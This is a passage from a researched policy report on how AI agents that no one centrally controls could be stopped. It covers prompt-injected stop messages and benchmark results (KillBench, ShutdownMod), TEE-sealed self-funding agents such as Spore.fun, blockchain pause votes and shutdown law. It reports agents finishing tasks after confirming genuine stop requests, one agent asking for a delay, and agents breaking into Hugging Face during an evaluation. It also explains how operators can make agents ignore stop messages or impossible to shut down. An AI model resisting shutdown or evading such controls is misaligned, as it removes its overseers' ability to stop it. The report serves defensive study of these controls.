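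In other ways, agents should be easier to stop than bots. Unlike most bot victims, operators know what they are running, and many would switch off a dangerous agent if somebody explained the problem. The FBI gave about 25 large internet providers information about Coreflood infections so that they could warn customers. Cloud companies and internet providers could pass on warnings about a faulty agent in the same way. An operator could then stop the agent with one command, whereas a victim of GameOver Zeus had to find and run a removal tool. Some operators would refuse because they depend on the agent or don't believe the warning, and a criminal might respond by moving the agent elsewhere.

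Agents also need far more computing power than Mirai, which could run on a cheap camera. Even a model small enough for a laptop needs more memory than almost any camera or router has, so a criminal who wanted agents on 100,000 such devices would have to put only the small agent program on each one and run the model somewhere else. If the model were a commercial service, its provider could cut off the criminal's account. If the criminal ran it on a few rented servers, seizing them would leave the agents unable to decide what to do next, although any ordinary malware installed alongside the agent program could keep running.

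## Stop messages placed where an agent will read them

Many independently run agents read the same websites, even though they share no command server that police could seize. A website's owner could put text in a page that makes visiting agents stop. The owner would not need access to an agent's code, model or computer, or need to know who runs it, so the text could stop even an agent running on a private machine with its own copy of the weights.

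When an agent reads a web page, the agent program converts the page into text and adds it to the model's input, next to the operator's task. The model cannot reliably tell which parts are instructions and which are just material to read. Stop messages rely on this weakness, and so does indirect prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in pages, emails or documents.

The stop message has to reach the model (delivery), and the model then has to stop (compliance). Delivery is r and compliance is c in the formula N(1 − rck). If half of all copies read the message and 47% of those stop, fewer than a quarter of all copies stop, and their operators can restart them.

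### Messages already on the web

Some website owners already put such messages on their pages for AI agents. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive, along with two databases of internet-facing machines, and confirmed 15,387 embedded instructions. Many were pranks or attempts to spoil an AI system's output, but about 4,100 were meant to protect personal information or copyrighted work, and 1,181 told the reader to terminate with an error. Google found similar messages in a scan, including one that sends agents to a page that never finishes loading.

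Such messages are still rare. In the archive, Khodayari and colleagues found them on 285 of 24.8 million sites, or about one in 87,000.

Many of the messages would also fail to reach an agent. About half were in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends along with a page. The researchers tested four common ways of presenting a page to a model, and only one included the headers. An agent that reduces pages to plain text would never receive a message placed there.

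In a test of compliance, 13 models summarised web pages containing 100 of the embedded instructions. Across 5,200 trials, small models followed the embedded instruction 4.2% of the time, large open models 1.2%, and medium-sized and closed models 0.6%. Compliance was highest when the pages were supplied as plain text, probably because this removes the formatting that shows somebody has hidden the instruction. Most of these messages were crude, though, and few were designed to halt an agent in the middle of a harmful task.

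### KillBench

In *AI Kill Switch for malicious web-based LLM agent*, Lee and Park (2025) set out to design messages that stop an agent when it reads them. They and a third author, Kim, later expanded the project into a benchmark called KillBench.

KillBench has 550 harmful prompts in eight scenarios. Five scenarios, including bias and misinformation, come from an existing benchmark called SafeArena. The other three are new and milder: collecting personal information, writing divisive posts and scanning a website for vulnerabilities. All the websites ran in a closed test environment, and the new scenarios used invented people, news articles and products.

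The team tested four agent configurations. The default agent read pages as text, and a multimodal agent also used images. A third agent was set up to ignore stop messages, and a fourth ran on a version of Qwen3.5 without its safety training. The first three each ran on Grok 4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6, so with the fourth there were 13 combinations of agent and model.

The team tested four kinds of message on each combination. They wrote one by hand in the style of a prompt injection, and another as a legal notice. The third was a string of characters that an algorithm had optimised against a small open model. For the fourth, called AutoGuard, one AI model proposed messages and another scored whether they stopped agents. A search procedure then chose the message that worked most widely. None of the models used in this search appeared in the final tests.

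The benchmark ensures that the message is in a page the agent reads. Its main measure is the number of halts on first reading divided by the number of trials in which the agent had not already refused the task. A halt counts if the agent stops at the step where it first sees the message or at the next one, and doesn't resume. For example, the default agent running GPT-5.2 refused 24.18% of the harmful prompts on its own and halted on the learned message in 62.75% of all trials, so its score was 62.75 / (100 − 24.18), or 82.76%.

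Averaged over the 13 combinations, the learned message halted 47.1% of the agents that had not already refused, the handwritten message 46.3%, the legal notice 22.6% and the optimised string 3.7%. The highest rate was 98.11%, for the learned message against the multimodal agent running Grok 4.3. The rate also depended heavily on the model, averaging 46.2% across all the messages for GPT-5.2 and 8.9% for Gemma 4.

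GPT-5.2's score may be too high, because some of the halts credited to the messages might have happened anyway. The model refused 62.2% of the harmful prompts with no message on the page, yet the benchmark classed only about a quarter of the default agent's trials with messages as the model's own refusals. But an automated judge found that the default agent's reasoning cited the learned message in 90% of its halts with GPT-5.2, so the message probably caused most of those halts.

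The model without safety training is the most relevant to open agents, because an operator who means harm would probably choose one like it. The legal notice stopped it in 0.16% of trials, but the handwritten message stopped it in 36.35% and the learned one in 39.47%. The team's explanation is that removing safety training removes a model's tendency to obey the law and refuse users' requests, but not its tendency to follow text that looks like a developer's instructions.

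That is better than one might expect, but a hostile operator can also set up the agent to disregard stop messages. Against such an agent, the learned message scored 16.4% and the handwritten one 7.7%. KillBench did not test this setup on the model that had lost its safety training, though a determined operator could easily do both.

### The cost to legitimate agents

A message on a public page also reaches agents doing harmless work. In the team's test of 250 benign tasks, GPT-5.2 completed 78.66% with no message, 22.00% with the learned message and 0.80% with the handwritten one.

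The team compares the messages by dividing the fall in benign success by the share of harmful trials halted. For the learned message, this is (78.66 − 22.00) / 49.96 = 1.13, so benign success fell by 1.13 percentage points for each percentage point of harmful trials halted.

| Message | Harmful trials halted, GPT-5.2 | Benign tasks completed | Cost per halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.66% | – |
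| Learned | 49.96% | 22.00% | 1.13 |
| Handwritten | 52.90% | 0.80% | 1.47 |
| Legal notice | 31.88% | 1.60% | 2.42 |
| Optimised string | 6.12% | 48.39% | 4.95 |

The halt rates in this table are shares of all trials, including those in which the model had already refused.

The figure of 1.13 compares percentages. Most websites presumably get far more legitimate agents than harmful ones, so it understates how many legitimate tasks the message would spoil for each harmful agent it stops. Suppose 1,000 agents visit a site and ten of them are harmful. At these rates, the learned message would stop about five of the ten and spoil about 560 legitimate tasks, or roughly 110 for each harmful agent stopped.

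The team suggests placing messages only where misuse does the most damage, such as payment pages, account settings and bulk downloads. This would spare agents that are only reading, but legitimate shopping agents would still encounter the messages when they pay. None of the four messages reliably stopped harmful tasks without also stopping harmless ones. Of the effective messages, the learned one came closest, perhaps because the search favoured wording that led the model to judge its task illegitimate over wording that simply ordered it to stop.

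KillBench's results deserve some caution because the study ran each combination only once, tested only web agents and used models that newer ones have since replaced. Real agents might never visit the page with the message, or might process the page in a way that drops the text. The benchmark also records whether an agent halted but not whether it had already done any harm.

### Newer models and planted requests

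In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in October 2026. They inserted a request to stop into recordings of agents working on programming tasks and observed what the model did next. In one test, they put the request in a file or database result that the agent read during ordinary work, and they counted stopping as a failure because anyone could have written the text.

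They also sent the agents genuine stop requests. Some agents could not check who had sent a request, while others had a tool to verify the operator's digital signature. All the figures below come from one set of tasks, Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Stopped on a planted request | Did not obey a genuine request, no signature check | Did not obey a genuine request, signature check available |
|---|---|---|---|
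| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26 of 32 | 4.0% | 1.1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 15 of 32 | 7.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 12 of 32 | 3.7% | 0.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 5 of 32 | 29.1% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 of 32 | 6.7% | 8.5% |
| Fable 5 | 1 of 32 | 23.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0 of 32 | 47.5% | 11.7% |

Planted text rarely stopped the open agents. The three models with downloadable weights, Kimi, DeepSeek and Qwen, stopped in 10 of 96 tests, while the four hosted models stopped in 54 of 128. Qwen 3.8, which is small enough to run on a laptop, never stopped. The planted text was a short, plain order, so a more elaborate message might have worked better. The agents were also doing harmless work, which gave them less reason to stop.

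Without a signature check, the models that most readily obeyed genuine requests also tended to obey planted ones. With the check, every model except DeepSeek obeyed genuine requests more often. Fable 5 had ignored 23.0% of them without the check and obeyed all of them with it. The two versions of the test differed in other ways, such as how many points in each recording they sampled, so the check may not account for the whole improvement.

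Agents sometimes failed to obey a stop request even after confirming that its signature was valid. In replays of real developers' sessions, they failed to obey only 1.4% of genuine requests, but in 60.8% of those failures the agent had already confirmed the signature. In one case, Kimi verified the request and then asked for a delay because it had finished a fix but not yet submitted it.

### Asking at the door and asking halfway through

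It may be easier to turn an agent away than to interrupt it. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) proposed a standard notice that a server can show AI agents when they log in or while they work. The test agents had valid credentials and harmless tasks, such as checking free disk space.

When the login notice asked agents to leave, GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each withdrew in all 20 trials, GPT-4o in 15 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 11. The open-weight Llama 3.3 registered the notice in only three of its 20 trials and never withdrew. Agents that saw a notice that only advised caution or asked them to slow down carried on in all 176 trials. The agents evidently distinguished a ban from a warning, a more selective response than KillBench's messages produced.

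When a stop order arrived halfway through a task, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did not stop in any of 40 trials. Neither model mentioned the order when it appeared in the output of a command. When it appeared as a message in the conversation, they acknowledged it in all 20 trials but still finished the task. Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, stopped in 16 of 20 trials with the order in command output. These are old models, but the results show that an agent can receive a stop message, understand it and carry on.

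Munirathinam then added a few lines to the agent program that searched each result for the stop notice and ended the agent's loop if it appeared. This worked in 120 of 120 trials across six models, against 28 of 120 when stopping was left to the model. The same kind of check could have stopped Yue's OpenClaw agent, except that here a server sends the stop word. An operator who has the program's code can delete the check.

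### Defences against prompt injection

Developers are trying to close the weakness that stop messages depend on because criminals can exploit it too. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports that the security company Zscaler tested an agent with 26 different models on fraudulent websites, and four of the models made a payment to the criminals.

Some defences against prompt injection train the model to reject unexpected instructions, as *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes. Others put a second model in front of it, such as the one in *PromptArmor* (2025), which looks for injected instructions in the agent's input and deletes them before the agent reads it. The guard in *WARD* (2026) inspects a page's code and a screenshot before the agent acts, and its developers trained it against attacks that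 adapt to it. A stop message from a stranger looks much like an attack, so a good filter would probably remove it too.

A malicious operator can install these defences as easily as a hospital can, and would want them to keep rival criminals from hijacking the agent, even without intending to block stop messages. But the defences are imperfect. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes injection as an evolving threat that can't be solved once and for all, so stop messages may keep working on some agents for years. It would still be a mistake to leave agents open to injection just to preserve this kill switch, because anyone who can post a comment on a page could use the same weakness to halt a hospital's scheduling agent or make it leak patients' records.

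The KillBench team regards its messages as a stopgap and suggests an authenticated access protocol, through which a site could state rules that agents must obey. Several proposals cover parts of this. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a file in which a site sets rules for agents, such as posting at most ten times an hour or asking a person before following a link. Agents comply voluntarily, and the site can then concentrate on blocking those that don't. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes a similar file that the server would enforce by reading each agent's declared identity and purpose. An agent that lied about its purpose would get the wrong rules unless the server could verify the claim, perhaps through attestation.

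A signed stop message would fit into such a protocol. The agent could keep ignoring orders from unknown web pages and still obey one signed with a key its operator had approved. This would resolve the conflict with injection defences for operators who want their agents to be stoppable. But a website could no longer stop an agent without the operator's agreement, which was the main attraction of putting the message in a page.

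## Agents on blockchains and shutdown by collective decision

Most operators can stop their own agents, even when nobody else can. Some developers have tried to give up that power, partly so that the public can be sure no person is secretly controlling the agent. They usually build on a public blockchain. Besides recording transactions, many blockchains run smart contracts, which are programs that can hold money and pay it out according to fixed rules. Nobody, including the author, can change a smart contract unless the author included a way to do so.

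### Locking out the deployer

In 2024, a team from the AI company Nous Research and the blockchain group Flashbots released TEE_HEE, an agent with its own account on the social network X. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* explains how the developers locked themselves out. They ran the agent program in a TEE, which hides the program's contents from the machine's owner, and gave it the passwords to an email account and an X account. The program checked that the email account had no recovery options, then replaced the password with one generated inside the TEE. It did the same for the X account, linked it to the email address, and removed any phone number, connected app or open session that could let a person back in. It also generated a cryptocurrency wallet key that never left the TEE. A signed attestation report let outsiders check that the published code had taken over the account.

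TEE_HEE's developers could not log in to the protected machine, but they pointed out that they could still stop the agent by unplugging the machine. The agent got its model's answers from an outside service, OpenRouter, which could have refused its requests. The program was also set to reveal the account passwords after seven days so that a person could take over again.

A deployer who wanted to remove these controls could go further. Hu and Long (2026) point out in *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* that Venice.ai sells answers from open-weight models for cryptocurrency, without requiring an account. Networks such as Phala rent out machines with TEEs on similar terms. An agent with its own wallet could pay for both. The deployer could put the agent's spending rules in a contract that nobody can amend, and keep no password or key. If a court then ordered the deployer to stop the agent, the deployer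 would be unable to comply.

In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use the title's term for AI systems that can pay for and extend their own operation without human involvement. They consider such agents a near-term possibility. Parts of the idea are older. *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (2024) describes a contract that ran on a test version of the Ethereum blockchain in 2022. Recent incidents with AI agents have been less extreme. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a security evaluation. Hyperdimensional's *on the loose* points out that they did not copy their weights or look for replacement computing power, which an agent trying to survive a shutdown would do.

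### Spore.fun

Spore.fun, which began on 25 December 2024, is a well-documented attempt to run self-supporting agents. Marvin Tong and the Phala team designed it as a contest in which agents had to earn money or die out. Each agent ran in a TEE on Phala's network, posted on X and issued its own token, a unit of cryptocurrency, on the Solana blockchain. The money it raised paid for its computing. Once the market valued all its tokens at $500,000, the agent could create offspring with slightly altered settings, such as how often they posted. An agent that missed this target within a set period, such as 14 days, was supposed to shut itself down. According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), holders of an agent's tokens could vote on the traits of its offspring.

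Hu and Rong (2025), in *Spore in the Wild*, followed the experiment for four months and interviewed two of its core developers. The agents did issue tokens, pay for computing and reproduce. The second generation had two agents, the third six, the fourth four and the fifth one. By 18 May 2025 only the original agent was still running. Its tokens had a market value of $1.1 million, and its wallet held $114,072.

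The agents needed human help to reach this point. Traders known as snipers bought new tokens the moment an agent launched them, leaving little for ordinary buyers, and the developers changed the launch procedure twice in response. Other people found they could make an agent repeat an insult by sending the insult so often that it filled the agent's memory. A TEE, which protects a program from the machine's owner, does not protect the model from messages that strangers send it.

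Accounts of whether the developers could stop the agents conflict. According to the 2025 study, the developers had a kill switch and could end any agent at will. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) states that even the original developers could not terminate an agent after deployment. *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (Hu and Rong, 2026) repeats this and stresses that the system is not hypothetical. The 2025 study is better evidence, because it draws on interviews with the developers and the later papers cite it for their descriptions of Spore.fun. The experiment therefore does not prove that anyone has run an agent its deployers could not stop.

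*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) presents a fictional Ethereum standard from 2035 that requires every agent to have a human owner and an heir. In the last stage of the scenario, an agent hires people to pass identity checks for it, sets up a fake human heir and inherits itself. Hu and Long built a website where people can draft instructions for an agent to carry out after they die, but have never activated one of these agents.

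### What a sealed agent still needs

A public blockchain is a poor place to run a large model, because thousands of computers would each have to repeat every calculation. The blockchain can hold the agent's money and rules, but the model has to run on somebody's machine. If it runs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), the machine's owner may be unable to see what is running but can still switch the machine off. If the agent's keys exist only in that TEE, the shutdown also cuts off the agent's access to its wallet and accounts. A careful designer would let the agent share its keys with TEEs on other machines, so that a copy could take over.

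A sealed agent also depends on its chip's maker, which could revoke the machine's attestation key. The cheap physical attacks of 2025 weaken the seal, since a host who can open the machine may be able to extract the secrets inside.

X was another weak point for Spore.fun. The platform limited each account to 2,400 posts a day, required a verified phone number for accounts that used its developer tools, and could suspend accounts it judged inauthentic. Hu and Rong (2025) therefore describe the agents' independence as provisional. An agent that earns money through fame on one platform is easier to stop than one that trades anonymously on a blockchain, because the platform controls the agent's access to its audience.

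An agent's money also limits how long it can run. Suppose a data-centre chip costs $2 an hour to rent, or $1,460 a month. The $114,072 in the Spore.fun agent's wallet would pay for one chip for about six and a half years. A model the size of Kimi K3 needs at least 18 such chips, so the same sum would last just over four months. These figures assume that the agent could sell its holdings at the quoted price, which is optimistic for a token whose value depends on people's interest in the agent. News of an attempt to shut the agent down might raise or lower that price.

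Running out of money might not stop an agent for good. Hu and Fangting point out that an agent on a blockchain freezes when it cannot pay for its next transaction, and that anyone can revive it by adding funds, even decades later. In the formula N(1 − rck), this would lower k, the share of stopped copies that stay stopped. But adding funds restores only the agent's ability to pay. Its model and memory must also still exist, and someone must provide a machine to run them.

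Hu and Rong define sovereignty narrowly, to mean that no single party can in practice override a system's continued existence. They argue in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* that an agent can be sovereign even if no part of it is fully decentralised, because it can move to another supplier when one comes under pressure. But *Sovereign Agents* acknowledges that such an agent remains vulnerable to failures at every layer. Both claims can be true, because losing something it needs stops an agent only until the agent, or a person who wants it to continue, can replace what was lost. An agent with backup keys, funds on several blockchains and a small model that runs on ordinary hardware would be hard to stop, much harder than Spore.fun's agents, which all depended on Phala and X.

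### Building in a collective stop

The technology that prevents a deployer from controlling an agent can also protect a stop function from removal. Suppose a developer writes an agent program that checks a smart contract before each action and halts if the contract is set to "paused". If the program runs in a TEE, attestation can show outsiders that the check is still there. The operator could still block the agent's connection to the blockchain or show it an old copy of the record. The program would therefore have to halt if it could not obtain recent, properly signed blockchain data, much as an agent halts when its lease expires.

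Somebody has to control the pause setting. Blockchain finance has tried several arrangements, because faulty contracts can lose millions of dollars in minutes.

A pause guardian is an account whose only power is to stop certain functions immediately. Compound, a lending service on Ethereum, has had one that can block new deposits and loans. It cannot stop people from repaying loans or withdrawing their money, and it cannot lift its own pause. These limits reduce the damage a dishonest guardian could do. Several people usually control such an account through a multi-signature wallet, which works only when enough of them sign. They can respond within minutes if enough of them are awake and reachable.

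In a token vote, each holder's influence depends on how many tokens they own. More people can take part than with a guardian, but voting is slower. In September 2021, a faulty update made Compound give away some of its own tokens, with about $80 million at risk at first. Nobody could switch off the payments directly because the guardian's powers did not cover them, and any change to the contracts required a process lasting about seven days.

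Token votes can also be bought. In April 2022 an attacker borrowed about $1 billion in cryptocurrency for the length of a single transaction and used it to get the two-thirds majority required for emergency action at Beanstalk, another financial project. The vote approved a transfer of the project's funds to the attacker, and the losses came to about $182 million.

Third, the people who run a blockchain can act together. On many newer chains these are validators, who deposit tokens, called a stake, and get voting weight in proportion to it. They can refuse a particular user's transactions or install software that changes the record. This works even if the contract's author did not include a way to pause it, but it affects a system that many other people rely on.

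### MakerDAO, The DAO and Cetus

MakerDAO issued Dai, a digital currency designed to stay worth one dollar. To create Dai, users locked up other cryptocurrency worth more than the Dai they received. Holders of another token, MKR, voted on the rules. When a new version launched in November 2019, MKR holders could force an emergency shutdown by depositing 50,000 MKR, about 5% of the total and then worth roughly $25 million, in a special contract. Once the deposits reached that level, anyone could trigger the shutdown immediately. It would stop the creation of new Dai, fix the prices of the locked-up assets, and let people claim their share of those assets.

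A small minority could therefore stop the system for everybody, which was useful protection if a hostile majority took over the ordinary votes. Depositors could not get their MKR back, which made a shutdown expensive and kept out attackers using borrowed tokens, as Beanstalk's did, since a borrower has to return them. Ordinary MakerDAO votes lacked this protection. In October 2020, a project called B.Protocol borrowed about 13,000 MKR, worth $7 million, used it to help pass its own proposal, and returned it in the same transaction. A very rich holder could still have paid to shut the system down, and later votes raised the threshold. MakerDAO shut down the older version of Dai in May 2020, but it had planned this well in advance, so the event gives little evidence of how holders would behave in a crisis.

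The DAO was an investment fund run by a smart contract on Ethereum. Its name stands for "decentralised autonomous organisation", a group that makes decisions by token vote and carries them out through contracts. The fund raised about $150 million in 2016. On 17 June that year, an attacker used a flaw in the contract to move 3.6 million ether (Ethereum's currency), then worth about $50 million. The contract's rules kept the attacker from withdrawing the money for about four weeks, which gave everyone else time to debate how to respond.

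At the time, Ethereum relied on miners, who competed to add transactions to the record. Developers first proposed that miners refuse transactions involving the stolen money. They dropped this plan in late June when researchers found that it would let attackers clog the network cheaply. The alternative was a hard fork, a change of software that would move the money to a contract from which investors could reclaim it. In an informal vote weighted by ether, about 87% favoured the fork, but holders of only around 5% of all ether took part. The fork happened on 20 July, 33 days after the theft. Opponents kept running the old software, and their version of the blockchain, Ethereum Classic, still exists.

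If the target were an agent, a split like this would leave it with a wallet on each chain. The majority could empty one, but the agent could keep spending from the other, although its money there would probably be worth less. Also, 33 days is far too long to wait if an agent is doing serious damage. The DAO's investors were lucky that the thief could not move the stolen money in the meantime.

Validators on the Sui blockchain acted much faster in May 2025. On 22 May, an attacker took about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange that runs on Sui, and moved roughly $60 million of it to Ethereum. Within hours, the validators began refusing transactions from two addresses that held most of the rest, about $162 million. A transaction on Sui needs approval from validators who hold more than two-thirds of the stake, so validators with just over a third can block it without the others' agreement.

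Returning the money required a software upgrade that would move the frozen funds without the attacker's signature. Validators and people who had lent them stake then voted on the upgrade from 27 to 29 May, with 90.9% of all stake in favour. The blockchain did not split, so those who disagreed had to accept the result or leave. The upgrade could not recover the $60 million on Ethereum, where Sui's validators had no power.

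| Collective stop | Who could act | Threshold | Time | What happened to the minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MakerDAO shutdown, 2019 rules | MKR holders | 50,000 MKR, about 5% | Immediate once the deposits were in | Up to 95% had to accept the shutdown |
| The DAO fork, 2016 | Miners and other users of Ethereum | None fixed | 33 days | Opponents kept the old chain |
| Cetus freeze, 2025 | Sui validators | Just over a third of stake | Hours | Could not prevent it |
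| Cetus recovery, 2025 | Sui validators and stakeholders | More votes for than against, with over half of stake taking part | Two days of voting | Had to accept it or leave |

*Sovereign Agents* lists validators among the parties who cannot intervene, arguing that they cannot censor particular contracts without breaking the rules. In the Cetus freeze, validators came close to doing that, and Sui's software already had a setting for refusing particular addresses. Validators could presumably freeze an agent's wallet in the same way. They could not access the program running in the TEE, but they could stop the agent from paying its host from that wallet.

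A freeze would be much harder on Ethereum. A single validator chooses the contents of each new block of transactions, about every 12 seconds, and the others normally accept it. At the peak in November 2022, nearly 80% of new blocks came through services that excluded transactions involving Tornado Cash, a program the US government had sanctioned. Even then, if each block had a 20% chance of including a transaction, the average wait would be only five blocks, or one minute. To freeze a wallet completely, a majority of validators would also have to reject other validators' blocks that include its transactions, which could split the chain.

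Influence in all of these votes came from tokens or computing power, so the people affected did not have equal weight. Companies and early investors often hold a large share of the tokens. Hu and Rong argue that rules built into shared technology need legitimacy, transparency, a way to contest decisions and protection against domination. Votes weighted by tokens do badly on several of these counts. A hospital patient harmed by an agent would have no vote unless they owned the right tokens, and even then a large investor who profited from the agent could have thousands of votes.

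### Proposals for governing agents

Some developers want agents to join a system of rules before anything goes wrong. ERC-8004, a proposed Ethereum standard, provides three public registers, one each for agents' identities, feedback on their conduct, and the results of checks on their work. In *Toward Web 4.0*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) found few projects that explicitly implement it. Of the 13 Ethereum standards they identified as directly concerning AI or agents, only two were final.

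Like a shared list of approved builds, the registers help services decide which agents to refuse, here based on bad reviews or a failed check, but they don't let anyone halt an agent's program. Another proposed standard, ERC-8126, would give each agent a risk score from 0 to 100, which would make refusals easier to automate. But an agent with a poor record could register under a new identity, and a group of agents could give one another good reviews. A service might reasonably require a long history from any agent that handles large payments.

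In *AgentCity*, Ruan and Zhang (2026) propose something much closer to a kill switch. Agents would propose and vote on rules for their shared work, software would carry out the rules, and people would settle disputes. Every agent would have a human owner on record. A panel of at least five people, and preferably seven, could freeze an agent or all of one owner's agents, and could also take part of the owner's deposit as a penalty. A separate program would compare each agent's behaviour with its past pattern and automatically freeze any agent that differed too much. The panel would then decide what to do.

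The deposits are meant to make bribing the panel too expensive. Each member puts up the value of the mission divided by the number of members. In a $700,000 mission with seven members, each would deposit $100,000, and by the formula, bribing the necessary five would cost at least $500,000. This is a good deterrent to someone who wants to steal the value of the mission, but it offers less protection against a competitor who would gain a million dollars from having the agents frozen.

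A freeze would cut an agent off from work and payment in AgentCity, but it might not stop the agent's program from running elsewhere. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that a tampered service could suppress the automatic freeze, because the service and the freeze would run on the same outside computers. If the human panel and most of the agents were corrupt, no safeguard would remain. Under the default settings, the system's treasury would take in $51,000 a month and pay out $98,700, so people would have to adjust the fees or payments.

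The paper describes planned experiments and leaves the results to a companion paper. The main experiment would run 200 simulated agents for 200 rounds, and a second would test up to 1,000 agents. The team had not yet chosen the main AI model. One prediction is that the panel would act within two voting sessions of an alert about agents conspiring to rig votes. But a program following fixed rules would stand in for the panel, so the experiment would not show how quickly busy people would respond.

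*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026), a longer working paper, also proposes separating these powers. In its design, software checks an agent's work before releasing it and sends disputed cases to a "Judicial DAO". Penalties include taking an agent's deposit and suspending its payments. The paper's main example, a cross-border financial settlement, is a design exercise, so it gives no evidence that suspending payments would work against an agent that resisted.

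*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tests a system in which programs, AI models and human experts check an AI system's reasoning, with their votes weighted by stake. It reached 72.4% accuracy and held up when 20% of the participants were corrupt. When something went wrong in work shared by several agents, it found the original cause 70% of the time, against 54% to 63% for standard methods. This could help a panel decide which agent to suspend, but being wrong in three cases out of ten would make it a poor basis for automatic shutdown. The tests did not measure whether anyone could make an agent stop.

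The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* found in August 2026 that mainstream AI developers had not yet adopted decentralised governance in any real way, and it lists unstoppable agents among the risks of combining AI and crypto. For now, a panel or a vote can suspend only agents whose owners have joined its system. Companies whose agents regularly trade with one another might find joining worthwhile, since they would get a known procedure and a human owner to pursue. Somebody who wants an agent that can't be stopped would have no reason to join unless important services refused to deal with agents outside the system.

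### Tornado Cash and code that nobody controls

Tornado Cash gave courts an early case about software that its makers could not switch off. It is a set of smart contracts on Ethereum that mixes users' deposits so that outsiders cannot easily match withdrawals to depositors. In May 2020 its developers gave up their power to alter the main contracts. The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022, alleging that it had been used to launder more than $7 billion, including money stolen by North Korean hackers.

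*Is Decentralized AI Governable?* cites research that found the sanctions sharply reduced transactions because other companies complied, but left the contracts intact. In May 2024 a Dutch court sentenced one of the founders, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison for money laundering. Hu and Rong call this an incapacitation gap, because the authorities could find and punish a responsible person but did not stop the program by doing so.

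A collective vote could not have stopped Tornado Cash either. Holders of its token could vote on some related contracts, but not on the main mixing contracts, which nobody could change. In May 2023 an attacker used a deceptive proposal to give themselves 1.2 million votes, more than all the legitimate votes combined, and took control of the voting system. The attacker could take tokens that holders had deposited for voting, but could not change the mixing contracts. This restriction protected users' deposits in the mixer from the takeover, but it also ruled out any legitimate decision to shut the mixer down.

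In November 2024 the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers by sanctioning Tornado Cash's unamendable contracts. The sanctions law allows the government to block foreigners' property, and the court held that these contracts were not property because nobody could own or control them or keep others from using them. The ruling concerned only this law, and using Tornado Cash to commit crimes remained illegal. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025.

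The same reasoning would apply only partly to an AI agent. A contract that held the agent's spending rules might be as ownerless as Tornado Cash's contracts. But the computer running its model, the factory that made the chips and the website where it found customers would still have owners. Hu and Fangting expect efforts to control ownerless agents to focus on such places, with websites removing the agents, currency issuers freezing their funds and data services refusing to serve them.

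Giving up control of a program may not protect the people who launched it. Roman Storm, another founder of Tornado Cash, went on trial in New York in July 2025. Prosecutors focused on what the founders had kept running and profiting from, including the website most people used to reach the contracts. On 6 August the jury convicted him of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money-transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. It could not agree on charges of conspiring to launder money and violate sanctions. In September Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction.

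## Who may order a shutdown under laws and bills

Prosecutors in the Tornado Cash case concentrated on what the founders still ran, since nobody could change the smart contracts. Similarly, lawmakers who want shutdown powers over AI mostly seek to make companies stop the copies they control, and usually leave out copies that other people run.

### California's SB 1047

California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The bill would have required developers to have the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before they started training any model that used more than 10²⁶ calculations and cost more than $100 million to train.

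The bill's first version defined "full shutdown" as stopping a model, with all its copies and derivatives, on every computer in the custody, control or possession of "a person". Open-source developers feared that "a person" might include strangers who had downloaded the weights. Developers cannot switch off strangers' computers, so on that reading they could not lawfully have published the weights of a model this large. Wiener amended the definition to rule this reading out.

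Under the final version, a shutdown had to stop the training of the model, the model itself where the developer controlled it, and any derivatives the developer controlled. Derivatives included exact copies, lightly retrained copies and copies combined with other software, so an agent built around the model would have counted as a derivative. A company that published its weights and also sold access to the model would have needed a way to stop its own service, but not copies on other people's machines.

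Some open-source developers still opposed the bill, because other duties would have continued after they released a model's weights. A developer would have had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives caused disasters such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage, and the state attorney general could have sued developers who failed to do so. Responsibility would have passed to anyone who spent more than $10 million on retraining the model. But removing a model's safeguards can cost tens of dollars, so nearly everyone who did that would have spent far less than $10 million, and the original developer would have remained responsible. This was a fair objection to the bill's liability rules, but it had little to do with the kill switch.

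A lesser-known clause of the bill covered companies that run large computing clusters. If a customer rented enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, the company would have had to be able to shut down whatever that customer was using to train or run models. The company could then have shut down copies on its cluster that the developer didn't control. But the clause would have missed most agents, because running a model takes far less computing power than training one.

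In his veto message, which the R Street Institute quotes, Newsom objected to applying "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of AI systems. He also warned that a law for the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The second point matters more for open agents, because small models are the ones that run on machines no hosting company can switch off.

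### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents built on its models had broken into Hugging Face. The company said this happened during an internal evaluation that prompts models to attempt advanced hacking, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

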